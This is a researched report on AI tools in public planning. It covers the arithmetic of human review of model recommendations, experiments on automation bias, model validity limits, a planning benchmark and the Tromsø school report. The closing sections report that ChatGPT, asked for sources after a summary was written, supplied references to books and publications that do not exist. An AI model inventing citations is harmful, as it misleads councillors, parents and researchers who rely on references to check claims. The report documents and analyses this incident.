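Suppose a model recommends approval or refusal in 1,000 of a council's cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer catches 30% of the errors, which leaves 35. She also overturns 2% of the 950 correct recommendations, which adds 19. The council ends up with 54 wrong decisions, four more than without review. If she caught 60% of the errors, it would end up with 39.

Let *e* be the model's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *o* the share of correct recommendations she overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

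*c* × *e* > *o* × (1 − *e*)

With *e* at 5% and *o* at 2%, she has to catch more than 38% of the errors. A better model raises that figure:

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Errors caught | Correct recommendations overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% | 2% | 54 |
| 50 | 60% | 2% | 39 |
| 10 | 60% | 2% | 24 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.5% | 9 |

In the third row, even a reviewer who caught all ten errors would leave the council with about 20 errors. Rare errors are also harder to notice. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for particular objects. The participants missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 in 100 did.

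An authority therefore has to measure *e*, *c* and *o*, and should measure them separately for wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals, which may do different amounts of harm. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, similarly counts how often people follow or override the AI when it is right and when it is wrong.

The overall rate at which officers overrule the model is a poor substitute. The first reviewer overturned 34 recommendations. If all 34 had been errors, 16 errors would remain. If none had been, the reviewer would have added 34 errors, bringing the total to 84. Figures on editing have the same weakness. MHCLG Digital reports that in around two thirds of cases officers made only minor edits to the output of Extract, the tool that digitises old planning maps. The output could have been good, or the officers could have missed errors.

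To find the errors that reviewers miss, the council needs some officers to decide a sample of cases without seeing the recommendations. The sample has to be large. If 1,000 cases revealed 50 errors and reviewers had caught 15, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%, so the council still wouldn't know whether its reviewers were above the 38% they need.

### Experiments on professionals

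In 2022 Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can lend legitimacy to flawed tools. He wanted agencies to show evidence that oversight works before relying on it. Newer experiments largely support his warning. They tested caseworkers, teachers and other professionals whose work resembles a planning officer's in some respects.

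In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A randomly chosen 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers varied the number of wrong suggestions from none to 21. On average, caseworkers answered 49% of the questions correctly alone and 70% with suggestions.

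Caseworkers did much worse at spotting the chatbot's mistakes. On the 35 questions where some of them saw a wrong suggestion, caseworkers working alone were right 38% of the time. Those who saw the wrong suggestion were right 18.5% of the time, and those who saw the correct one were right 73% of the time. This means they corrected fewer than one in five errors and rejected about 27% of correct answers. On the easiest questions, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy from 75% to about 30%, so many caseworkers gave up an answer they would have got right alone. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its real accuracy.

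The researchers had asked the officers not to look anything up, and officers who can open the drawings may do better. Under-reliance is also a risk, as well as over-reliance. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot in which caseworkers tended to use a real chatbot less over time.

Professionals may not fully correct a wrong suggestion even when they can work out the right answer. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers could see which of the five answers were correct, so they could work out that the fair mark was 8 in some cases and 2 in others. The researchers told each teacher that the proposed mark came from either a colleague or an AI system, choosing the label at random. When the proposed mark was too harsh, the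 teachers' own marks missed the fair mark by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had proposed it and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After statistical adjustment, the AI label made this error 22% larger. When the proposed mark was too generous, the label made no detectable difference.

The original error was three points, so teachers left about half of a harsh error in place even when they thought a person had made it. The AI label added much less. This suggests that most of the problem comes from starting with any proposed answer, as the inspector did in *Smith*. It also suggests that reviewers might leave a wrong recommendation to refuse in place more often than a wrong recommendation to approve, though planners may not behave like teachers.

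The result partly revises earlier work. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and did not find that people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert. The first two experiments tested ordinary citizens, and in one of them people followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them more careful.

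Reviewers may also fail to correct a bias they know about. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some worked alone, some had an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had an AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Participants were told which kind of AI they had, but Gaudeul and colleagues report in the conference abstract that they followed the biased AI as often as the fair one, in 55% of cases. Random choices would have matched the AI about half the time, so participants were not simply obeying it. Replacing the biased AI with the fair one reduced gender bias in their choices, but not nationality bias.

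Experience seems to offer limited protection against an AI's mistakes. In an experiment on judging tutoring, reported in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors who saw only the AI's verdict were wrong on 66% of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with 76% for people recruited online. Among the Los Angeles caseworkers, years of experience made little difference. Practice with a particular tool may not help much either. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers report that people in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even after being told how the algorithm worked.

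### When people and a model do better together

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. As models improve, people will outperform them at fewer tasks.

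Child protection is an encouraging exception. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a trial in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For about half of 4,681 children, chosen at random, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of removal to foster care. Those children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the others. Their score on a broader index of harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Teams investigated about the same number of families as before but chose them better.

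Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better with the score than the algorithm would have done alone. They could not test this directly, because letting the algorithm decide was legally and practically impossible. Several features of the arrangement may explain the result:

- The algorithm used a family's past records but not the current allegation, so the team knew something important that it did not.
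- The team heard the whole allegation before anyone looked up the score.
- The score came without a recommendation.
- The workers knew what information went into it, and they had to agree unanimously on what to do.

An officer who reviews a complete draft report is in almost the opposite position, because the tool has processed every document she has and she may not have read them all. She can regain an advantage by visiting the site or ringing the applicant, which is how she might learn about the neighbour's storeroom or the woman's wheelchair. A council that uses the tool to cut site visits would remove the main reason to expect her review to help.

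*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports similar evidence from a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. When an algorithm replaced managers in assigning cases to analysts, the share of cases completed on time fell by 5 percentage points. Adding a suggested completion date to a case raised that share by about 4 points. The managers may have had information about the cases and analysts that the algorithm lacked, while the suggested dates still let analysts use their own knowledge.

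### Remedies for rubber-stamping

The most direct remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's output. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people recruited online, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs, in which participants had to decide first, wait for the AI's advice, or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants disliked the most effective designs the most, so officers under pressure might try to bypass them.

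Judging first also uses up the time the tool was meant to save, so a council could require it in only a random tenth of cases. If an assessment takes five hours without the tool and 2.1 with it, the average would rise to about 2.4 hours, and the time saved would fall from 58% to 52%. The council would also collect the independent decisions it needs to estimate its error rates.

Minimum review times have had some success when applied selectively. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), forced pauses when users' trust in the AI was high reduced their reliance on wrong advice. But a fixed minimum for every case would delay the simple ones, and an officer could meet it by leaving the page open without reading it.

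Seeded errors are mistakes that a manager plants to see whether reviewers catch them. Airports have long inserted fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage for this purpose. The method solves the sampling problem described above. If reviewers caught 60 of 200 planted errors, their true catch rate would probably lie between 24% and 37%, which is below the 38% they need. A council should use closed applications, so that a planted error can never reach an applicant, and mix in correct drafts to see how often officers overturn those. It should also plant omissions, such as a missing letter about bats, because an officer can spot a wrong measurement by checking the drawing but can't tell from the page that a letter is missing.

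Requiring reasons for agreement would remove the imbalance that Privacy International describes at the Home Office. The nearest evidence is a 2000 study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which students made fewer automation errors if they expected to answer for their accuracy. Written reasons are a weaker form of accountability now that a language model can produce them in seconds. Scrutiny can also make people rely on AI too little. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers followed AI recommendations less, and did worse, when an evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI. It might work better to ask the officer for the strongest point against the draft and where in the file she found it, but a council would need to test that too.

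Adding a second reviewer may not make review safer. In another experiment, published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews in a flight simulator were as likely as individuals to follow wrong automated advice or miss problems the automation had not flagged. Training about automation bias reduced the first kind of mistake but not the second.

A second reviewer could help more by checking only the cases where the first one disagreed with the model. In the original example, the first reviewer overturned 15 wrong recommendations and 19 correct ones. If the second reviewer checked those 34 cases and was right about 90% of them, the number of wrong decisions would fall from 54 to about 38. But disagreeing with the model would then be more trouble than agreeing, so the first reviewer may stop doing it. To counter this, the council would also have to send the second reviewer a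 random sample of the agreed cases, without saying which were which.

Sweden's MASAI trial, which covered about 106,000 women, used AI to decide how many people should read each breast scan. High-risk scans went to two radiologists and most others to one. The radiologists could see the AI's findings, and they found 29% more cancers than the usual two readers did, with 44% less reading. Planners rarely find out so clearly who was right, but assigning a second reviewer where the risk is highest could work in planning too.

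There is less evidence that changing the interface helps. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that two ways of presenting analysis written by a language model made no significant difference to accuracy or over-reliance. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), users who had to answer reflective questions still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. Warnings may make people more alert. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of warned participants later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the others, but someone can notice that a tool makes mistakes and still miss most of them. Research summarised in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) suggests that explanations help only when they make the advice easier or more worthwhile to check. Linking each claim in a draft to the relevant part of a drawing should therefore help an officer more than adding another fluent paragraph.

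### Catching errors and holding authority

Suppose a council has a second model check the first, and wrong recommendations fall from 50 to five. The second model would catch far more errors than either reviewer in the example, but no accountable person would have decided anything. The decision stays with councillors if they read the evidence on Mill Lane, question the engineers and choose freely, even if the model's choice would have been better.

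A tool can also change what reviewers care about, even as it makes their predictions more accurate. In 2021 Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated decisions about bail and government home-improvement loans. Risk scores made their predictions more accurate. But in the loan decisions the scores also made them more risk-averse, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%, although nobody had decided that the government should lend less. A flood score at the top of every planning file might similarly lead officers to refuse houses that the council's own threshold allows.

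A tool can have too little influence as well as too much. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on judges in Kentucky who changed their decisions in response to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier practice. The judges kept their authority, but that alone does not show that defendants were better off.

Automation bias is a legal problem even when the outcome is right. Zerilli et al., in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, warn that officials who succumb to it risk unlawfully fettering their discretion or improperly delegating it. But, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out, it is hard to prove that someone wrongly followed a machine unless there is a known right answer. Many planning judgements have no known right answer, so the council cannot calculate a catch rate for them.

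A planning authority could test how much the AI's draft influences officers' decisions. It would select 100 closed applications that experienced planners consider finely balanced, then give one group of officers drafts recommending approval and a similar group drafts recommending refusal, with the same facts in both. If the first group approves 80 and the second 30, the draft has determined the outcome in about half the cases. Counting errors would not detect this, because either outcome would be defensible in every case. If the two groups approve nearly the same number, the officers are making the decisions, whatever their error rate.

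*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out two conditions for human control. The first, which that test covers, is that the system's behaviour must respond to a person's reasons. The second is that someone can trace the behaviour to a person who understood it and could have influenced it. A manager could check the second condition by asking an officer, a week after she refused an extension and without the draft in front of her, why she refused it and what would have changed her mind.

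A council needs only the first kind of review for tasks such as reading old maps. If officers' corrections add more errors than they remove, the council can audit a sample instead of checking every output. When an officer has to weigh a neighbour's light against an applicant's need, accuracy figures cannot justify removing her from the decision. She should write down her own view before she sees any recommendation. On Mill Lane, councillors should see the flood forecasts from the start, but they should see the model's choice of street only after they have debated and recorded their own.

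## Where a model's results stop being valid

When a council tests its model, or tests the officers who review it, the results show only how they perform on cases like those in the test. If a drafting tool gets 5% of house extensions wrong in a test, the council still doesn't know how often the tool would be wrong about blocks of flats. A model's scope of validity is the set of places, periods, populations and questions for which someone has shown that it works.

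A forecast can also be more accurate for a whole county than for each village in it. Suppose a model forecasts ten births a year in each of a county's 100 villages, with a typical error of three either way. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the typical error in the county total of 1,000 is only about 30. The typical error is therefore about 3% when planning the county's maternity beds, but 30% when planning a village school.

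A model usually still returns a number when it is given a case it was not designed for, and that number appears in the same format as all the others.

| Boundary | How a planner might cross it |
|---|---|
| Another jurisdiction | A Welsh council uses a tool tested only on English applications |
| A changed climate or market | A flood model fitted to the last 50 years scores houses that will stand for the next 50 |
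| A rare group | A tool tested on 60 extensions, three of them for wheelchair users, assesses another wheelchair user's |
| A new question | An officer forecasts housing supply from records kept to process applications |
| A plan that changes behaviour | A model forecasts traffic on a wider road from what drivers do now |

### When the world changes, or the plan changes it

The flood town's model is perfectly calibrated, but only for the climate in its records. If each plot's yearly chance of flooding doubles, its chance of staying dry for 50 years is roughly squared. A plot that had a 90% chance of staying dry would then have an 81% chance, so its risk of flooding would be 19%, while the map would still show 10%. At the 20% threshold, the town permits building on 850 plots and expects 37 of the houses to flood, but about 71 would. Engineers should add a climate projection to the model, but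 they cannot yet confirm it from flood records.

Markets change as well. The Roskill Commission forecast about 40% more air passengers for 1980 than London's airports actually had. Part of the reason was probably the 1973 oil crisis, which came after the commission reported.

Sometimes a plan changes the conditions its model assumed. Suppose 40,000 drivers a day spend 30 minutes on a congested road, and a model predicts that an extra lane would cut this to 20. The prediction may be correct if the same 40,000 drivers use the road, but a faster road also attracts people who used to take the train, travel at night or stay at home, and the queue may return. The economists Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner found in 2011 that driving in American cities rose roughly in proportion to the length of motorway lanes.

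Flood walls can have the same effect. If a wall cuts each home's yearly chance of flooding from 2% to 0.5%, an average of 0.5 of the 100 homes behind it will flood each year instead of two. If the wall makes the land look safe and developers build another 400 homes there, the average rises to 2.5, more than before the wall. A planner can model these reactions, but needs evidence from places that have already built something similar, because data on how people behaved without the wall doesn't show how they will react to it.

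### How far a new case lies from the training data

Planners can measure some limits of a model's validity from its inputs. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2021) proposes a way to do this for models that map the environment from scattered field samples. It defines a model's "area of applicability" as the area where conditions are similar to those in its training data, so its average error there should match the error measured in testing.

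The testing they have in mind is cross-validation. The modeller divides the training data into groups called folds, trains the model on all but one fold, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for every fold. The method then works as follows:

1. Put every input on a common scale, by subtracting its average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply each input by its importance in the model.
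3. Measure the straight-line distance from the new case to the nearest training case.
4. Divide this by the average distance between all pairs of training cases.

The result is the dissimilarity index:

index = distance to nearest training case ÷ average distance between training cases

An index of 0 means the new case has the same inputs as a training case. An index above 1 means the distance from the new case to its nearest training case is greater than the average distance between training cases.

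To find the cut-off, the modeller calculates the same index for each training case, using the distance to the nearest training case in a different fold. They then discard outliers, defined as values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the 75th percentile, and use the largest remaining value as the cut-off. If the middle half of the values ran from 0.2 to 0.4, for example, anything above 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.7 would be an outlier. A new case whose index exceeds the cut-off is outside the area.

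Suppose a flood model has learned from four plots, far too few in practice but enough to show the calculation. The plots stand 2 or 6 metres above the river and 100 or 500 metres from it, one for each combination. The standard deviations are 2 metres for height and 200 metres for distance from the river, so the two heights are two standard deviations apart, as are the two distances. If height has an importance of 2 and distance from the river 1.5, these differences count as four units and three units. The plots therefore form a rectangle of three units by four with diagonals of five, and the average distance between pairs is four. Each plot is three units from its nearest neighbour. If each plot is its own fold, all four have an index of 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, which becomes the cut-off.

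| New plot, 100 metres from the river | Distance to nearest training plot | Index | Area of applicability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 metres above the river | 2 | 0.5 | Inside |
| 2 metres below it, behind a bank | 4 | 1.0 | Outside |
| 12 metres above it | 6 | 1.5 | Outside |

The last plot has the highest index but is probably the safest of the three. The index measures how unfamiliar a case is, and a model can be right about an unfamiliar case by luck or because the pattern continues.

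Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated mapping tasks for which they knew the true values. Inside the area, the models' errors were on average close to what cross-validation had predicted, and outside it they were much larger. In one task, on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.07 inside and 0.44 outside. Disagreement among the model's decision trees, a more common warning sign, did not match where the errors were. However, the simulated values followed closely from the inputs, whereas real floods and house prices do not. Within the area, the index was also a weak guide to the size of the error, since estimates based on it explained on average only about a fifth of the variation.

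The cut-off is partly a convention. In an earlier version of the paper, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) used the 95th percentile of the training values, which gave a cut-off of 0.59 for the same task instead of 0.64. A plot that scored 0.62 would have been outside the area in 2020 and inside it in 2021.

The choice of folds, the groups of data held out in turn for testing, matters more. In *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024) mapped the number of plant species across South America from clustered survey sites. With random folds, the model appeared to explain 71% of the variation. It explained 47% when the test sites were about as far from the training sites as most of the continent is. A simpler model, with five inputs instead of eleven, also scored 71% with random folds but did better than the full model on the harder test.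 A council buying a flood model should therefore ask whether the supplier held out random houses or whole towns, because a model tested on random houses has probably been trained on data from the houses next door.

The method compares only the inputs that the model uses. If the model has no input for culverts, a plot beside a blocked culvert will look the same as a safe one. Meyer and Pebesma therefore say that being inside the area is necessary for a reliable prediction but does not guarantee one. For the same reason, the index misses many changes in climate or behaviour. A training plot with an index of 0 today will still have an index of 0 in 2076, however much more it rains, unless rainfall is among the inputs. The index also cannot detect when someone asks the model a new question.

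A new case also falls within the cut-off whether one training case resembles it or a hundred do. In *Estimation of local training data point densities*, Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025) suggest counting the training cases within the cut-off. In the example, the plot 4 metres above the river has two. Predictions in the paper's simulations tended to be better where the count was higher, so a planner would do well to ask for the count too.

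The council still has to decide what happens to plots outside the model's area of applicability. Meyer and Pebesma recommend showing no predictions there, which at least makes the gap visible. Officers could then assess those plots themselves or pay for a survey of land below river level. The survey would also extend the area.

### What a run of clean tests allows

The index is hard to apply to a language model because the model's input is free text rather than a short list of measurements. A council will mostly have to rely on testing the model, and good results on a few tests can give the council too much confidence in it.

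Suppose a council tries a drafting tool on 60 closed applications and finds no failures. If the tool's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find how high the rate could be without making a clean run very surprising, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when they had not yet seen a disastrous complication. The rule works well for more than 30 tests.

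| Tests without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Failures in 1,000 applications at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 50 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

A tool that passes sixty tests without an error could still get 50 applications in every 1,000 wrong. How many tests are enough depends on how bad a failure would be, which councillors also have to judge when they set a threshold.

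The rule assumes that testers would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects" reported to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them, how many patients took part and for how long. If the council's testers read only the finished drafts, they would learn nothing about omissions from 60 clean tests.

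The rule also assumes that future cases will resemble the tests. If all 60 applications came from one estate of similar houses, the 5% applies only to that estate. If only three came from wheelchair users, the council knows very little about how the tool treats them. The rule is too rough for so few cases, but the exact calculation allows a failure rate as high as 63%, even if the tool handled all three correctly. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the earlier tests no longer count.

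*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits, such as the one the rule of three gives, can backfire when people use them in further calculations. Suppose the council's old tool failed 30 times in 1,000 tests, a rate of 3%, and a new one has passed 60 tests out of 60. If the council enters the rule's upper limit of 5% as the new tool's failure rate, it will keep the old tool, although the new one is probably better. The paper recommends starting from what people already know, such as how often similar tools fail, and considering the full range of possible rates. Starting from "no knowledge" still requires a choice, because two standard ways of expressing it give the new tool expected failure rates of 1.6% and 0.8%. The rule of three is most useful for answering the claim that 60 clean tests have proved a tool safe.

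### Small classes and the 2020 exam grades

The exam algorithm that gave England's "mutant" housing formula its nickname is a well-documented case of a model being used on groups too small for it. The government cancelled school exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers then submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject.

For most classes, the exams regulator, Ofqual, used the ranking but not the teachers' grades. Ofqual's interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), explains how the model predicted the share of a school's students who would reach each grade in a subject:

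predicted share = past share + *r* × (share expected of this year's students − share expected of past students)

The expected shares came from students' results in earlier exams, and *r* was the proportion of students with such results on record. In the report's example, 6.7% of a school's past students had got an A*. This year's group had slightly better earlier results, so its expected share was 6.5%, compared with 5.2% for past students. The predicted share was therefore 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2) = 7.9%. The model then assigned grades by matching the teachers' ranking to the predicted shares. In a class of 35, the top three got an A*, the next five an A, and so on down to the student ranked last, who got a fail. Ofqual then adjusted grades nationally.

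The model predicted how a class would do as a whole, but that prediction was no longer valid when the model used it to grade individual students. The student ranked last failed because the model predicted that about 3% of the class would fail, even if she would have passed the exam.

Predictions of this kind need large numbers of students. If a school enters four students for music each year, one gifted violinist raises the share of top grades by 25 percentage points. Ofqual accepted that no statistical model could reliably predict grades for very small groups. For fewer than about 15 students, counting both past and present entries, it gave more weight to the teachers' grades. In a leaflet for schools, Ofqual described this as a sliding scale. One formula it considered would have given the model 90% of the weight for a class of 35 with 105 past students, and 56% for a class of five with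 15 past students.

The teachers' grades were the best evidence available for small classes, but they were generous. If Ofqual had used them for everyone, 13.9% of A-level grades would have been an A*, compared with 7.7% the year before. Teachers told the regulator that they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. The model removed this advantage for students in large classes, but students in small classes kept some of it. Small classes are common in private schools and in subjects such as Latin. News reports in August 2020 said the share of A-level grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points in private schools and by 0.3 in sixth-form and further education colleges, where classes are usually large. Class size probably explains much of that gap.

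After protests, the government let students keep the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). Students in large classes were then graded as generously as those in small ones. Some smaller differences remained in the teachers' own grades. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that grades had risen slightly more in private schools and marginally more in small groups, but that students in the most deprived areas had closed some of the gap with others.

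Ofqual was right to use the model only for classes large enough to give valid results. The unfairness arose because the method used for smaller classes was more lenient than the model. Ofqual's headline accuracy figures could not be used to detect this, because they left out schools with fewer than ten entries in a subject.

A council could make the same mistake by using a model for ordinary extensions and sending unusual ones to officers. If officers approve 95% of the unusual cases and the model recommends approving 85% of the rest, the difference might come from the cases or from who assessed them. The council can find out by also having officers decide a random sample of ordinary cases without the model.

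### Old records and a new question

Councils keep planning records to process individual applications. Governments now want to use the same records to count the homes on the way, but adding up the applications gives far too high a total. The Housing Pipeline, the dataset that Badii and colleagues built to correct this, shows how ordinary record-keeping produces the error.

Planning applications fall into only a handful of types, but the raw records contain 14,879 different entries for them. Authorities have recorded decisions such as "approved" and "refused" in over 32,000 ways. The type was missing for around 832,000 applications and needed correcting for another 1.6 million. Descriptions can also mislead. For example, a reader can mistake the number of beds in a care home for a number of homes. These problems need not mislead an officer who has the file open and knows what her colleagues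 mean.

Repeat applications are the larger problem. A development in South Norfolk first appeared in 2013 as a proposal for 385 homes. Its developers later submitted a revised scheme for 375, then applications for phases of 89 and 246. Adding these up gives 1,095 homes on a site where no more than 385 were ever planned. About two in five project histories contain more than one full or outline permission.

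The government's published series removes duplicates only if they occur within 12 months of each other, while the Housing Pipeline links them across years. Badii and colleagues regard the official series as a fair indication of planning activity in a given year but not of how many separate homes developers have proposed. National planning rules changed in December 2024, and over the following year the number of homes in outline applications rose by 59% in the official series and by 107% in the Housing Pipeline. A minister defending the new rules and a critic could therefore each cite a different figure from a reputable source. The researchers point out that neither figure shows that the rules caused the rise.

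The new dataset also has a limited scope. Its first results cover outline applications, which are the first substantive stage for only around half of proposed homes, and a proposed home may never be built. The researchers' model for identifying applications for new housing classified 99.3% of a test sample correctly. At that rate, it would mislabel about 33,000 of the 4.7 million descriptions that seemed to propose homes. This hardly matters for a national total, but if many of the errors came from one council with unusual practices, that council's figure could be badly wrong.

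### Language models on Chinese and American planning questions

A language model tested in one country may fail in another because planning law and institutions differ. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?*, tried to measure this with UPBench, a set of 405 questions in a Chinese and an American version. They sorted the questions into five levels of thinking and gave them to 25 models.

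| Level | What the model had to do | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Choose the one correct statement | 89.6% |
| Understand | Choose all the correct statements | 55.3% |
| Apply | Solve a short planning problem | 76.2% |
| Analyse | Decide whether a claim is true or false | 81.8% |
| Evaluate | Supply the right term for a description | 37.9% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that models recall facts and analyse well but are poor at understanding how concepts relate. The scores don't establish this, because each level has its own question format. A model that guesses will get half the true-or-false questions right and almost none of those that ask for a term. Similarly, a model that judges any single statement correctly 86% of the time would score 86% on true-or-false questions, but only 55% (0.86⁴) on questions that list four statements and give credit only for getting all of them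 right. The apparent weakness in understanding could therefore come entirely from the format. They report that the pattern persisted when they allowed for how difficult experts found the questions, but that adjustment would not remove the effect of guessing.

The "evaluate" questions are also a poor test of judgement. In one example, the model is given a description of a city with several centres and has to supply the phrase "multiple nuclei model". Planners cannot tell from a low score on such questions whether a model can weigh a neighbour's loss of light against an applicant's need.

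Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 91.1 on the American version and 47.2 on the Chinese one. A fault in how the questions were posed or the answers were read is at least as likely to explain the gap as a lack of knowledge about Chinese planning. On the simplest Chinese questions, which asked only for recall, the model scored 40.7, while most models scored over 90, including some much smaller ones.

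On average, the eight models developed in the United States did 13.6 points better on the American version, while Chinese models did about equally well on both versions. Three of the eight, including Gemini, had gaps of 24 points or more and account for most of that average. The other five had an average gap of about three points. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model overall, scored 86.4 and 82.5 on the two versions. There is some sign that models do better on their home country's planning system, but for most the difference was small.

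The two versions also differ less than their names suggest. The American planners' exam questions are not public, so the researchers wrote part of the American version by putting American institutions into questions from the Chinese exam. One question in the English set asks whether towns usually grow without planning guidance. The explanation for the correct answer, "false", relies on Chinese government policy, so an American planner could reasonably have got the question wrong.

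Deng and colleagues' test cannot support their description of some planning tasks as "irreducibly human". Of the 25 models they tested, 22 were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the other three were inexpensive commercial models. The researchers acknowledge that stronger models would probably score higher. Even a perfect test of the strongest model would not settle whether it should be allowed to do the task.

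A council will learn more about whether a current model works on its applications from its own cases than from a general benchmark. It should use applications decided after the model's training data ends, so that the outcomes cannot be in that data, and give them to the model in the form officers would use. It should add extra cases from any group that is rare in its files. To show that the model misses a relevant policy in fewer than 1% of cases, the council would need to test it on about 300 applications without a miss, and on another 300 each time the supplier changes the model.

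## Planning reports built on few or false sources

A council can test a drafting tool on old applications because experienced officers can say what each draft should have contained. The research chapter of a plan to close schools has no known correct version to compare it with, so councillors and parents rely on its citations, which should let anyone check where a claim came from. In Tromsø, a city in northern Norway, readers who checked found that some of the cited books did not exist.

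### How the invented sources got into Tromsø's report

In October 2021 Tromsø's municipal council decided to have fewer and larger schools, with up to about 600 pupils in a primary school and 900 in a lower secondary or combined school. In January 2024 the chief executive's management team appointed a group to work out what this meant for each school and kindergarten. The municipality was also trying to cut several hundred million kroner from its spending.

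Tromsø kommune opened a consultation on two of its documents on 18 February 2025. The *Strukturdokument* (2025) contained the proposals, such as closing Lunheim school and moving its pupils to two others. The *Kunnskapsgrunnlag* (2025), or "knowledge base", presented the evidence. *Skolen min*, by Giske, Skog and colleagues, describes an investigation by the local newspaper iTromsø and reports that eight schools would have closed.

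The municipality later commissioned a review from the consultancy PwC, *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025), which explains how the false references arose. The project group favoured using AI to reduce the work of writing, and its members mostly used ChatGPT on private accounts. One of them gave ChatGPT an existing text about school size, asked for a summary and then asked for sources. ChatGPT added references, some of them to publications that did not exist.

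The text was written before the references were added, so its claims could not have been based on them. Someone who writes about a study after reading it can say where a claim came from, but asking for a source after writing the claim may produce a reference that only looks suitable.

PwC lists seven invented sources. One was a 2018 book on quality in schools attributed to Thomas Nordahl, a real professor of education. Nordahl said that people had misinterpreted him before but had never quoted something he hadn't written (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1009*). The chapter that cites the invented book also discusses his real research, which probably made the false reference more believable.

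Teacher-education staff at the University of Tromsø found the problem in March, when they checked the references before responding to the consultation. They alerted journalists. iTromsø then searched university archives, a library catalogue and Norway's national register of research, and phoned the researchers named in the report. It also used an AI detector, which estimated that AI had generated 9 of 18 references. Because a detector's estimate is based only on wording, it is much weaker evidence than failing to find a book in any catalogue and hearing from its supposed author that he never wrote it.

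### What the chat logs showed

The municipality refused to release its ChatGPT logs, partly because it did not regard them as documents. iTromsø discovered that the municipality had already sent them to PwC. After months of appeals, the county governor, who represents the state, decided that freedom-of-information law covers such logs, and iTromsø received several hundred pages.

Giske and colleagues report that the project leader had told ChatGPT not to check the quality of the text and sources. According to an iTromsø headline from September 2025, the municipality had asked ChatGPT which schools could close. Giske and colleagues write in one place that ChatGPT wrote the whole report and in another that it wrote part of it. The second claim fits the other evidence better, because iTromsø found that officials had copied many pages from older reports without saying so.

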